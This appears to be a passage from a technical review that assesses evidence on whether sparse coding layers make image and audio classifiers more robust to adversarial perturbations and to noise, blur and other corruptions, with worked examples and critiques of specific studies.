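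The attack chose a random wrong class for each test image and changed the pixels in steps of 0.005, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, until the network was 90% confident in that class. Pixels had to stay between 0 and 1, but the size of the perturbation was otherwise unlimited. The attack could take up to 500 steps and always succeeded, usually in far fewer. The measure of robustness was therefore the mean squared distance between the original and perturbed images, rather than accuracy under attack.

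Paiton and colleagues matched calibration by dividing each network's scores by a constant, chosen so that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same for both networks in each pair. In the first MNIST pair, the constant was 0.65 for the LCA network and 1 for its partner, which made the LCA network easier to push to 90% confidence.

In seven of the eight pairs, the LCA network required a larger average perturbation. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST and smaller with the deeper classifier on both datasets. Adding first-layer units did not increase the advantage, although the geometric argument suggests that it should. Paiton and colleagues suspect that they did not add enough. The MNIST results fit the prediction about direction well, and one perturbation made a 1 look like a 3. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations did not resemble the target class for either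 kind of network.

On MNIST, the LCA networks' higher accuracy could explain part of their advantage, but hardly in the first pair, where the gap was only 0.05 points. On CIFAR-10, their lower accuracy may have helped them under this stopping rule. A calibrated network that is right on 56% of images is, on average, less confident than one that is right on 61%, so the attack may have to change a typical image more to reach 90% confidence. Stopping as soon as the label changes would avoid this problem, but Paiton and colleagues did not test this.

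The pairs also differed in their use of dropout, which switches off random units during training. The two-layer MNIST network without an LCA used dropout in its first layer, and the matching network with an LCA did not.

### Masked gradients

The size of a perturbation measures robustness only if the attack found nearly the smallest one that fools the model. A defence can prevent this by masking gradients, making them zero, noisy or misleading without removing the small perturbations that would fool the model. The model then looks robust, but a different attack may still fool it. Paiton and colleagues note that many published defences proved ineffective under careful scrutiny.

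Iterative encoders are at risk of this for two reasons. The first is that inactive units have no gradient. At the input (1, 0.1), the second unit outputs exactly zero, and a tiny change to the pixels leaves it at zero, so the gradient doesn't steer an attack towards d₂. Yet raising x₂ by just over 0.05 would activate the unit. Ordinary ReLU units have the same weakness, but the leaky ReLU units in Paiton and colleagues' control networks do not, so gradients may have guided the attack better on the control networks.

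The other risk is that the attacker ignores the loop. The correct gradient of the active part of the code is (D₊ᵀD₊)⁻¹D₊ᵀ, which an attacker can compute from the exact formula given earlier or by backpropagating through all the iterations. Treating the LCA as a single pass leaves out the inhibition and replaces the gradient with D₊ᵀ. At (1, 0.5), an attack on the first unit then moves along (1, 0) instead of (0.8, −0.6) and needs a 25% longer perturbation to increase the output by the same amount. The attack still succeeds, but the model looks 25% more robust than it is.

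To address this problem, Paiton and colleagues checked the gradient values by hand in every model and repeated the test with a second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, that explicitly trades off perturbation size against success. The second attack found smaller perturbations, but the LCA network still needed larger ones than its partner. However, they ran the second attack only on the two-layer, 768-unit MNIST networks, and it relies on the same gradients as the first. They don't specify how they computed gradients through the LCA's iterations. Every attack reached 90% confidence, so the gradients can't have been zero everywhere, but an attack using slightly wrong gradients would also have reached 90%, with a larger perturbation. Perhaps the best evidence that the gradients were sound is that the MNIST perturbations moved towards the atoms, as the theory of inhibition predicts.

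An adaptive evaluation is meant to remove such doubts by tailoring the attack to the defence. For a sparse code, this would mean computing exact gradients through the encoder, starting from several random points near the image so that different units are active, and increasing the number of steps until the attack stops improving. The evaluation should also include an attack that uses no gradients. If a transfer or query attack beats the white-box attack under the same perturbation limit, the white-box attack is too weak, because a white-box attacker could have used the same perturbation.

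### Attacks computed on another network

Transfer attacks avoid differentiating through a sparse code, but they test whether perturbations made for one model also fool another. *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) compared a multilayer sparse coding network with five convolutional networks on telling photographs of the actress Halle Berry from those of other people. The sparse coding network had learned to reconstruct both a face and an image of the person's printed name from one shared top layer of 512 units, and a linear classifier used that layer's activity. Its layers also received feedback from the layers above them.

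Springer and colleagues computed perturbations on one convolutional network, DenseNet121, and applied them to all the others. The four remaining convolutional networks became significantly less accurate, while the sparse coding network's accuracy barely changed. Random noise with the same mean and spread reduced the convolutional networks' accuracy much less, so the pattern of the perturbation mattered, not just its size.

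Relative to its usual variation, the activity just below the output shifted by 0.05 in the sparse coding network and by 0.08 to 0.68 in the convolutional ones. InceptionV3 had the 0.08 shift but still lost accuracy, so a nearly stable representation doesn't guarantee a stable label.

Springer and colleagues argue that the sparse coding network resists the perturbations because it learns general features of faces and because its feedback pulls the code back towards a stable state. A simpler possibility is that perturbations might fail to transfer to any network that differs enough from the one they were computed on, whether or not it uses sparse codes. All five convolutional networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so a perturbation that exploits DenseNet121's features is likely to exploit features in the others too. The sparse coding network had a different architecture, objective and training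 history. Attacking one sparse coding network with perturbations computed on another would help to settle this, and Springer and colleagues leave it as an open question.

They tried one direct attack, estimating the sparse coding network's gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording the effect. The resulting perturbations fooled the network, and they conclude that it is protected only against attackers who don't have access to it. They also describe the networks' accuracies as competitive, but the match is imprecise because, with only 150 test images, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 2.4 points.

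### Attacks with full knowledge of the sparse layer

*LCANets* (2022) put an LCA at the front of standard deep networks and tested them with adversarial attacks. The LCA's atoms serve as the filters of the first convolutional layer, where the same small filters apply at every position in the image. The rest of the network, a ResNet, takes the LCA's code as input. These networks had competitive clean accuracy on images and on videos of human actions, and they were also more accurate on corrupted images, which the next section covers.

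Under white-box attack, however, the sparse layers were "not very robust", contrary to earlier hypotheses. Teti, who presented the work, describes the attacks as the first with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. They used projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeats small gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. On UCF-101, a dataset of action videos, Teti compared an LCANet with an ordinary ResNet, a ResNet whose first layer imitates the visual cortex, and a ResNet trained on attacked images (adversarial training). He concluded that LCANets do not withstand a full white-box attack, although the LCANet was competitive with the other networks under a query attack on the same dataset.

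Masked gradients or poor transfer would produce this pattern, which casts doubt on earlier claims of robustness that relied on weaker attacks. Teti lists Paiton and colleagues' experiment among earlier studies whose attacks had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. That criticism is fair for Springer and colleagues' transfer attacks, but it seems too harsh for Paiton and colleagues, who attacked the LCA network itself and traced the path of one attack relative to the network's atoms.

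The negative result may not hold for every design. In audio classification, networks with LCA layers at several depths resisted white-box gradient attacks better than both standard networks and networks with only one LCA layer.

### Why the results differ

The three main experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Springer and colleagues | Paiton and colleagues | *LCANets* |
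|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Another network only | The tested network, with an unspecified method for the LCA gradient | The tested network, including the sparse layer |
| Limit on the attack | Small perturbation | 90% confidence, any size | Fixed maximum size |
| Data | Faces, two classes | Digits and small grayscale photographs, ten classes | Videos of human actions |
| After the sparse layers | Linear classifier | One or two layers | Deep ResNet |
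| Result for sparse coding | Almost no loss of accuracy | Larger perturbations in seven of eight pairs | Little robustness |

The limit on the attack could explain why the last two columns differ even if both studies are right. Suppose an ordinary network typically fails when each pixel changes by 0.015, and an LCA network fails at 0.020. A comparison of distances would clearly show that the LCA network needs a perturbation a third larger. But at the common limit of 8/255, or 0.031, both networks would fail on nearly every image, so their accuracies under attack would be almost identical. A sparse code can therefore make an attack measurably harder without making the network safe. Reporting accuracy at a range of limits would show both effects.

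Sparse coding also gives less protection when the classifier that follows it is deep. An attacker then doesn't have to activate any particular atom strongly, because small changes across many units can add up in the later layers. Paiton and colleagues predicted that a single LCA layer would help less with deeper classifiers and more complicated data, and their results were consistent with this. They also accept an earlier argument that a standard classifier adds its own vulnerability, however good the representation it receives.

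*Architectural Adversarial Robustness* identifies a difficulty with making every layer sparse. Solving a sparse coding problem iteratively is more stable in theory than a single pass, but solving a separate problem for each layer lets errors accumulate from one layer to the next. The paper instead proposes deep pursuit, which finds the activities of all layers together by solving one optimisation problem.

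The effect of the dataset is harder to separate from the other factors, because no study ran the same attack on the same architecture across all the datasets. MNIST is probably the most favourable case for sparse coding. Digits consist of a few strokes, so the atoms can resemble parts of digits, and moving an image towards the atoms of another class noticeably changes what it shows.

### A guarantee based on the encoder gap

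Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, proved that a linear classifier on a sparse code gives an image the same label under every perturbation up to a certain ℓ2 length, which they compute separately for each image. Because this is a proof and not a test against a particular attack, it doesn't depend on how good the attack was.

Their proof relies on the encoder gap. At the optimal code, every active atom has a dot product with the residual of exactly λ in absolute value, and every inactive atom has one of at most λ. An inactive atom that is far below λ won't become active after a small change to the input. To compute the gap τₛ, choose a number of atoms s, set aside the s atoms that are closest to λ, and measure how far below λ the next closest one is. The label can't change for any perturbation of length ν or less, provided that

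ν ≤ min{ τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c }

The margin ρ is the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score, and c is the greatest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. The constant ηₛ depends on how much the atoms overlap and is zero when they are perpendicular. It is the smallest number for which any weighted sum of s atoms has a squared length between 1 − ηₛ and 1 + ηₛ times the sum of its squared weights. The first term in the brackets limits which atoms can be active, and the second keeps the resulting change in the code too small to change the predicted class.

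In the two-atom example, the input (1, 0.1) has the code (0.7, 0) and the residual (0.3, 0.1). The residual's dot product with d₂ is 0.26, which is 0.04 below λ, so with s = 1 the encoder gap is 0.04. For the classifier that picks the larger output, ρ is 0.7 and c is √2, so the second term is about 0.49. The certified length is the smaller term, 0.04/2 = 0.02. The second atom becomes active only after the input changes by 0.05, and the label changes only after 0.36, so the guarantee is correct but covers about one eighteenth of the distance needed to change the label.

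Sulam and colleagues consider their assumptions mild compared with those of earlier proofs, which required the data to come from a sparse model. Their proof assumes inputs of length at most 1, atoms of length 1, a code that exactly minimizes the sparse coding cost, ηₛ below 1 and a positive encoder gap. They measured positive gaps on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Still, the guarantee can shrink to nothing in several ways:

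- The encoder gap is close to zero, because some inactive atom is about to become active.
- The classifier's margin is small, as it is for images near a class boundary.
- The atoms overlap too much. Computing ηₛ exactly is generally impractical, and a simple upper limit for it is s − 1 times the largest overlap between two atoms. With an overlap of 0.6, this limit passes 1 at s = 3, and the formula then certifies nothing. With an overlap of 0.054, as in one of Sulam and colleagues' synthetic tests, it allows s up to 19.

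Overlap between atoms is the most serious problem for images. Large dictionaries contain many similar atoms, and a convolutional dictionary also contains copies of each atom shifted by one pixel, which usually overlap heavily with the original. Sulam and colleagues say the conditions may become prohibitive in that case. The proof would then not cover the first layer of an LCANet, so the successful attacks on LCANets don't contradict it.

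No certified length can exceed λ/2, because the gap can't exceed λ. A larger λ raises this limit but leaves less information in the code, which tends to make the classifier less accurate.

On MNIST, Sulam and colleagues trained a dictionary of 256 atoms and a classifier together, using labels, and added a penalty that kept the atoms nearly perpendicular. This is feasible with 256 atoms in 784 dimensions, but not in the overcomplete dictionaries (more atoms than pixels) that sparse coding often uses. For each perturbation length, they counted the test images that the model classified correctly and certified. On 200 images, the results were comparable to those of randomised smoothing, which can certify any classifier by classifying many noisy copies of each input. The sparse coding certificate takes much less computation and holds with certainty, while the smoothing certificate has a small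 chance of being wrong. Neither result shows that an ordinary network of equal accuracy would be easier to fool, since such a network may be robust even if no one has proved it.

The same work includes a second theorem, which limits how much a model's loss under attack can differ between training images and new ones. It is weaker in practice. For 784 pixels, 256 atoms, λ = 0.2 and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the main term in the limit is more than six times the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Reducing that term to the largest possible loss would take about 3.4 million images.

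### Sparsity without competition

Some of the benefit credited to sparse coding may not need an iterative encoder. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) used a front end that keeps only a small fraction of an image's coefficients (2% in the main test) before a linear classifier distinguishes the digits 3 and 7. Clean accuracy was 98.59% with the front end and 98.20% without it. An attack of strength 0.25 reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. With the front end, accuracy was 97.31% when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system and 94.62% under a white-box attack. The white-box result is impressive, but the task has only two classes and the classifier is linear. The defence also weakened as the front end kept more coefficients.

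Sparse principal component analysis (PCA) makes the atoms sparse, while the code may still use all of them. Ordinary PCA describes each image by its dot products with a few fixed patterns, or atoms, along which the data vary most. These patterns usually involve every pixel, whereas sparse PCA restricts each one to a few pixels. Its encoder is a single matrix multiplication, with no competition between units.

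If every pixel can change by up to ε, an attacker can shift the dot product of an image and a pattern by at most ε times the sum of the pattern's absolute values. For a pattern of length 1, that sum is 28 if the pattern is spread evenly over 784 pixels, but 4 if it is spread over 16. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can therefore shift the first dot product by 2.8 and the second by only 0.4. An ℓ2 limit removes this advantage, because a perturbation of a given length can shift both dot products by the same amount. A sparse pattern may also carry less information about the class, so it makes the classifier harder to fool only if it reduces the margin proportionally less than it reduces the maximum shift.

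In experiments on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, classifiers using sparse PCA components lost accuracy more slowly under white-box and black-box attacks than classifiers using ordinary PCA components, while their clean accuracy remained competitive. The advantage persisted when a small nonlinear network replaced the linear classifier. Both kinds of PCA use a linear encoder, so this comparison isolates the effect of sparsity better than a comparison between an LCA and a ReLU network. But because the sparsity is in the atoms, the result provides little evidence about the inhibition that Paiton and colleagues credit for robustness.

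### Combining an LCA layer with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard for judging these defences. In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, it lowered an image classifier's clean accuracy from 92.66% to 79.41% but raised its accuracy under the 8/255 ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 43.27%. Accuracy was only 19.98% under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the sum of all pixel changes. The paper's sparse coding front end requires no adversarial training. It could be tuned to approach the adversarially trained network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks while also providing some robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

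Sparse coding can also be combined with adversarial training. *LCANets* found that an LCA layer significantly increased the robustness of adversarially trained networks to both attacks and corruptions. Teti reported the comparison for ResNets on CIFAR-10. Paiton and colleagues had predicted such a gain but not tested it. They reasoned that inhibition changes how a network computes its code, while adversarial training changes the data it learns from.

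A likely explanation is that the LCA's sparse first layer does little to stop small changes from growing in the later layers, but those layers can learn to suppress them when the network is trained on attacked images. The gain from adversarial training is more useful in practice than the LCA's weak resistance on its own, but it is harder to attribute to sparse codes because adversarial training can change clean accuracy by more than ten points. A fair comparison would use two adversarially trained networks with equal clean accuracy, one with the LCA and one without, and attack both with exact gradients.

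## Do sparse codes hold up better under noise, blur and distortion?

A network that fails under adversarial attack may still perform well on images with noise, fog or unfamiliar handwriting, because these are not chosen to harm that network as much as possible. Sparse codes withstand random noise fairly well, but they can be very sensitive to small warps that don't change an image's class.

### How corruption benchmarks work

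A corruption benchmark damages the images of an existing test set in standard, automated ways. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) describes the version for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. This version has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severity levels, for a total of 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent benchmark for CIFAR-10.

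The usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. To calculate it, researchers add up a network's error rates at the five severities of each corruption type, divide by the same sum for a reference network, and average these ratios over all types. A relative version first subtracts each network's clean error, so like retained accuracy, it can favour networks that are inaccurate on clean images. Studies on CIFAR often leave out the reference network and average the error rates directly.

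Networks with nearly equal clean accuracy can have very different corruption errors even if none of them uses sparse coding. In *From Code to Field* (2025), two convolutional networks that classify diseases from photographs of mango leaves had clean accuracies of 99.4% and 99.5% but mCEs of 63.4 and 48.9. *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) compares two ways of encoding images as pulses. Their clean errors on CIFAR-100 were nearly identical, but one had a corruption error of 50.8% and the other 56.9%. On CIFAR-10-C, the difference was only 0.6 points. Comparing one matched pair on one dataset therefore gives weak evidence about a whole class of representations.

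An average also doesn't show how accuracy falls as damage gets worse. A curve of accuracy against severity starts near the clean accuracy and, if the damage becomes severe enough, ends near the level of guessing. Two networks with matched clean accuracy therefore tend to differ most at intermediate severities, and the average gap between them depends on which severities the benchmark includes. The horizontal distance between the curves is often easier to interpret, because it measures how much more damage one network can take before its accuracy falls to the other's. If one network is already more accurate on clean images and the gap never widens, its higher clean accuracy most likely explains its advantage on damaged images.

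### LCANets on CIFAR-10-C

*LCANets* tested ResNet18 and ResNet50 with LCA front ends on CIFAR-10-C against the same networks without an LCA, an adversarially trained ResNet18, and VOneNets, whose first layers are a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1). The LCA networks were significantly more accurate than standard networks under various corruptions, and Teti describes their robustness to corruption and noise as state of the art.

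He calls their clean accuracy competitive, but when accuracy is near its maximum, a small gap on clean images can predict a large one under corruption. An LCA network's advantage under corruption would therefore be stronger evidence of robustness if the network was slightly less accurate on clean images, and weaker evidence if it was slightly more accurate.

VOneNets are a useful control because they have V1-like filters but no sparsity or competition between units. They are also more robust than ordinary networks. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), a V1 front end improved a ResNet18's mean accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images by 10.3% relative to the plain network, with a small loss of accuracy on clean images. The same front end improved VGG16 by only 2.8%, while a model of the retina improved the two networks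 by 12.7% and 13.7%. Some of an LCANet's robustness could therefore come from the V1-like filters in its first layer, and the size of the gain may depend on the rest of the network. The most direct test of sparse coding is to compare an LCANet with a VOneNet that has the same later layers.

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2022) reports that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images when the perturbation size is well chosen. The adversarially trained network is therefore a strong baseline only if it was trained with suitable perturbations.

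### A sparse layer with matched clean accuracy

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, report accuracy on clean and corrupted images for two more closely matched networks. Their SDNet-18 is a ResNet-18 whose first convolutional layer solves a sparse coding problem, using two iterations of FISTA and λ = 0.1. They trained the whole network, including the dictionary, by backpropagation on labels, so SDNet-18 has a different encoder from ResNet-18 but the same learning rule.

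Both networks have 11.2 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 classified 95.54% of clean images correctly and SDNet-18 classified 95.20%. With 10,000 test images, this gap would pass an equivalence test with a margin of one point, however the networks' errors overlapped, and it favours the ordinary network. These are the accuracies under Gaussian noise:

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
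| ResNet-18 | 79.43% | 56.17% | 34.86% | 28.23% | 23.45% |
| SDNet-18, λ = 0.1 | 81.78% | 63.50% | 43.86% | 35.84% | 27.92% |
| SDNet-18, λ adjusted to the noise | 84.76% | 74.87% | 61.38% | 54.77% | 48.84% |
| Adjusted value of λ | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

With λ unadjusted, the sparse layer adds 2.4 points of accuracy at the lowest noise severity, 9.0 at the middle severity and 4.5 at the highest. SDNet-18 is then about as accurate at severity 4 as ResNet-18 is at severity 3, so the sparse layer makes up for roughly one level of noise. With λ adjusted, SDNet-18 at severity 4 is nearly as accurate as ResNet-18 at severity 2.

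The unadjusted result is the fairer comparison, and it is encouraging. Under Gaussian noise, SDNet-18 averaged 50.58% accuracy and ResNet-18 averaged 44.43%. A second sparse network, SCN, averaged 50.79%, although it was only 94.36% accurate on clean images. However, none of these figures includes the spread across training runs. Miller and colleagues found only a loose relation between clean accuracy and accuracy under Gaussian noise, so retraining could change the gaps between the networks considerably.

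It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from sparsity. Only 52% of the values in SDNet-18's sparse layers were zero, and a ReLU produces about as many zeros when its inputs are equally likely to be positive or negative. Solving the sparse coding problem more accurately did help, especially under noise. On ImageNet, increasing the number of FISTA iterations from two to eight raised clean accuracy by 0.32 points, to 69.79%, and accuracy with adjusted λ by 1.75 points under Gaussian noise and 3.68 under impulse noise.

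### Why a larger λ helps with noise

Dai and colleagues justify the adjustment with a stability theorem from earlier work on convolutional sparse coding. The theorem applies when noise e is added to a clean input that is an exact weighted sum of atoms with code z. If z is sparse enough and λ is proportional to the length of e, the code of the noisy input uses only atoms that z uses, and its distance from z is at most a constant times the length of e.

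The two-atom example shows why λ must grow with the noise. Let the clean input be (1, 0), which is d₁, so that z = (1, 0). Noise of (0, 0.2) changes the input to (1, 0.2). With λ = 0.1, the code is (0.7875, 0.1875), and the second atom is active only because of the noise. With λ = 0.4, the code is (0.6, 0), with only the correct atom active. In general, noise of length ε can't activate the second atom if λ is at least 2ε.

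The larger λ also shrinks the correct weight from 1 to 0.6. In this example, the code with λ = 0.4 is further from z than the code with λ = 0.1, at a distance of 0.4 compared with 0.28. Raising λ keeps out wrong atoms but also weakens the weights of the right ones, and accuracy falls if λ is too large. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy on noisy images rose and then fell as λ increased.

The theorem only partly explains SDNet's results. It assumes that clean images are exact sums of a few atoms and that the encoder finds the exact solution. But SDNet-18 stops after two iterations, and its atoms were trained to separate classes.

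### Setting λ at test time

A user rarely knows how much noise an image contains, so Dai and colleagues estimate it from the residual, which is larger for noisier images. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on clean images with λ = 0.1.
2. Add known amounts of one type of noise to the training images. For each amount, record the average residual and find the λ that gives the best accuracy.
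3. Fit a straight line that predicts the best λ from the residual.
4. Measure the average residual on the test images, and use the line to choose λ for them.

The procedure never uses test labels, but it uses labels for the noisy training images in step 2. The user must also know the type of noise, because the fitted lines differ between types. The procedure then averages the residual over many test images with the same damage. ResNet-18 received no comparable adjustment, so the 20-point gap under Gaussian noise between it and the adjusted SDNet-18 reflects both the encoder and the knowledge of the noise.

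An experimenter could adjust an ordinary network in several ways, such as raising the activation thresholds in its first layer by a rule fitted to the same noisy images, or filtering the noise out of the images with a strength that depends on the noise level. The simplest option is to train on noisy images, since the procedure already assumes that the type of noise is known. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a ResNet-18 variant trained with Gaussian noise in half of each batch. This variant reaches 93.24% accuracy on clean images and 85.04% on CIFAR-10-C. The adjusted SDNet-18 averages 66% over its four types of noise, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because the leaderboard's figure includes milder types of damage.

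Adjusting λ still has an advantage over training with noise, because it lets SDNet adapt to a new noise level without retraining. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* reports that networks trained with Gaussian noise can overfit to the noise level used in training, which lowers their accuracy on other corruptions.

Dai and colleagues tested only additive noise, because their objective penalises pixel-by-pixel differences between an image and its reconstruction. The adjustment raised average accuracy from 50.58% to 64.92% under Gaussian noise but only from 54.13% to 57.48% under impulse noise, which replaces some pixels entirely. Blur would probably be harder still, because it removes fine detail that a reconstruction can't restore, and a smoother image is unlikely to have the larger residual that triggers an increase in λ. The evidence on blur comes mainly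 from the CIFAR-10-C results in *LCANets*.

The adjustment also raised SDNet-18's accuracy under an adversarial ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 from 0.11% to 35.18%. But Dai and colleagues computed the perturbations for the network with λ = 0.1, so an attacker who knew the new λ might reduce accuracy much further.

### Learning λ during training

*Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TA-CSC, a network that learns a separate λ for each sparse layer by backpropagation through the FISTA iterations. The method is based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should discard as much of its input as possible while keeping what the task requires. The loss is the classification loss plus a small penalty on the average absolute value of the codes.

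After training, they adapt λ to corrupted images without labels. They freeze the other learned parameters and use 100 corrupted images to minimise a loss with two parts. One part increases with the reconstruction error relative to clean images, and the other rewards a larger λ. This removes the need for noisy labelled images, and it works about as well as Dai and colleagues' procedure:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Speckle | Impulse |
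|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.54% | 44.43% | 57.88% | 62.16% | 51.72% |
| SDNet-18 | 95.20% | 50.58% | 63.29% | 67.11% | 54.13% |
| SDNet-18, λ set by Dai and colleagues' method | | 64.92% | 71.13% | 71.42% | 57.48% |
| SDNet-18, λ set by Qin and colleagues' method | | 65.26% | 71.84% | 71.67% | 58.33% |
| TA-CSC-18 | 96.18% | 51.62% | 63.95% | 68.23% | 54.26% |
| TA-CSC-18, adapted λ | | 66.79% | 72.24% | 71.93% | 59.22% |

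TA-CSC-18 has higher clean accuracy than SDNet-18, and before adaptation it is only about one point more accurate under Gaussian noise. Most of the gain under noise comes from adapting λ after training rather than learning it during training.

The accuracies on corrupted images that Qin and colleagues give for ResNet-18 and SDNet-18 match those of Dai and colleagues to the last digit, so these figures don't independently replicate the earlier comparison.

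Qin and colleagues add a control that could have settled whether λ matters. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using averages recorded during training, and noise makes these averages inaccurate. Re-estimating them on noisy images needs no labels and no sparse layer. Qin and colleagues report accuracies of 64.91%, 71.11%, 71.39% and 57.45% under the four types of noise for an SDNet-18 with re-estimated averages.

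The four figures in this row are within 0.03 points of those that Dai and colleagues obtained by adjusting λ, and the three for ImageNet are within 0.04. Two different procedures are unlikely to agree so closely, so the row needs checking before anyone relies on it. If the figures are correct, re-estimating a few averages achieves nearly everything that adjusting λ does, and doing the same for ResNet-18 might improve it by a similar amount. Qin and colleagues' method also allows re-estimated averages alongside the new λ, which makes the contribution of λ harder to isolate. Both studies lack a needed control, a ResNet-18 with re-estimated averages.

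### Other encoders and sounds

The quality of the encoder's solution can matter even when the dictionary and λ stay the same. In *WARP-LCA*, Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024) study an LCA with a hard threshold, which does not shrink the weights of active units. This gives sparser codes, but the objective then has many local minima, and an LCA that starts from zero can settle in a poor one. They train a convolutional network to predict the LCA's final internal states and start the LCA from that prediction.

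On CIFAR-10, the prediction lowered the reconstruction error after 1,000 iterations from 0.0112 to 0.0086 while using slightly fewer active units. Kasenbacher and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the test images, reconstructed them from their sparse codes and passed the results to three pretrained classifiers. All three were more accurate with the predicted start at every noise level, although that version ran for 200 iterations and the plain LCA for 800. The experiment compares only two sparse encoders, so it doesn't show whether either is better than an ordinary denoising method.

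*LCANets++*, a 2023 extension of LCANets to sound, shows unusually clearly how unequal clean accuracy affects such results. The models had to distinguish recordings of the words "yes", "no" and "stop" with background noise. A lower signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), means more noise.

| Network | No added noise | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 92.0% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 69.2% |
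| With one LCA layer | 94.0% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| With two LCA layers | 96.2% | 91.4% | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ResNet18 | 97.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% | 84.7% |
| ResNet18 with one LCA layer | 96.6% | 95.8% | 92.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet18 with several LCA layers | 97.1% | 95.9% | 92.8% | 85.3% |

With two LCA layers, the small network is 7.6 points more accurate than the plain network at 15 dB, but it is also 4.2 points more accurate without noise. Its higher clean accuracy could account for the whole advantage at 15 dB. If noisy accuracy rises linearly with clean accuracy in log-odds, with a slope of 1, then based on the plain network's results, a network with 96.2% clean accuracy should reach 83% at 15 dB. The network with two LCA layers reached only 76.8%. For the network with one LCA layer, the predicted accuracy is 75% and the result was 76%. The true slope is unknown, however.

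The ResNet18 networks are much better matched in clean accuracy. With several LCA layers, clean accuracy is 0.1 points higher and accuracy at 15 dB is 0.6 points higher. *LCANets++* attributes the small gain to the larger network's greater inherent robustness, but the closer match in clean accuracy could be another reason.

A second test applied Gaussian noise to the networks' input sound features. The strongest noise lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6% in the plain network and from 95.0% to 90.0% in the network with two LCA layers. The LCA network was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy fell five times as much.

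### Small warps change sparse codes more than swaps

Noise is a poor model of the variation that makes recognition difficult. Two people's handwritten 3s differ in the position and curvature of their strokes, which is closer to a warp. Seung fitted 784 atoms to 50,000 MNIST digits and measured how much the codes changed under three kinds of very small change to the image:

- Noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel.
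- A swap moves the image slightly towards another randomly chosen image, usually of a different digit.
- A warp moves the points of a 5 × 5 grid by random amounts, typically a quarter of a pixel, and bends the image smoothly between them.

He measures sensitivity as ‖Δr‖/‖Δx‖, the length of the change in the code divided by the length of the change in the image. Dividing by ‖Δx‖ corrects for differences in size among the three image changes. If the pixels were the representation, the ratio would always be 1.

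Across 4,000 samples, the sparse codes were most sensitive to warps, less sensitive to swaps and least sensitive to noise. A classifier needs to be more sensitive to swaps than to warps, since swaps usually change the class and warps preserve it. The codes' order of sensitivity was the same for all five values of λ that Seung tried, from 0.03 to 3.0, although the atoms ranged from small spots and strokes to whole digits.

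His backpropagation network reached 97.7% validation accuracy, and its hidden layer was less sensitive to warps than to swaps. The network had trained on the same images, without any artificially warped copies.

Seung did not match the two representations on accuracy. The hidden layer had also learned which differences between digits to ignore from labels, which the dictionary did not have. The reversed order is still informative, because rescaling a representation changes its sensitivity to warps and swaps by the same factor.

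### Why overlapping atoms amplify warps

Seung's explanation starts from the exact formula for the active weights given earlier. If a small change in the image leaves the same atoms active, the part of the formula that contains λ doesn't change, so

Δr₊ = (D₊ᵀD₊)⁻¹D₊ᵀΔx

If the change in the image is a weighted sum of active atoms, Δx = D₊v, the formula gives Δr₊ = v, so the code changes by exactly those weights. For example, adding a small amount ε of d₁ raises the first weight by ε and leaves the others unchanged. Since d₁ has length 1, the image also changes by ε, so the sensitivity is 1.

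Now add ε of d₁ and remove ε of d₂. The first weight rises by ε and the second falls by ε, so the code moves a distance of ε√2. The change in the image is ε(d₁ − d₂), and its squared length is

ε²(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² − 2 d₁·d₂) = 2ε²(1 − d₁·d₂)

Dividing the two lengths gives the sensitivity:

‖Δr‖/‖Δx‖ = ε√2 / (ε√(2(1 − d₁·d₂))) = 1/√(1 − d₁·d₂)

The more two atoms overlap, the less the image changes when one replaces the other, while the change in the code stays the same. The code's sensitivity to changes in the image therefore rises from 1.4 at an overlap of 0.5 to 3.2 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99.

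In the running example, the overlap is 0.6 and the input (1, 0.5) has the code (0.4375, 0.4375). Adding 0.1 × (d₁ − d₂) to the input moves it by 0.089 and moves the code by 0.141, to (0.5375, 0.3375). The ratio is 1.58, which matches the formula.

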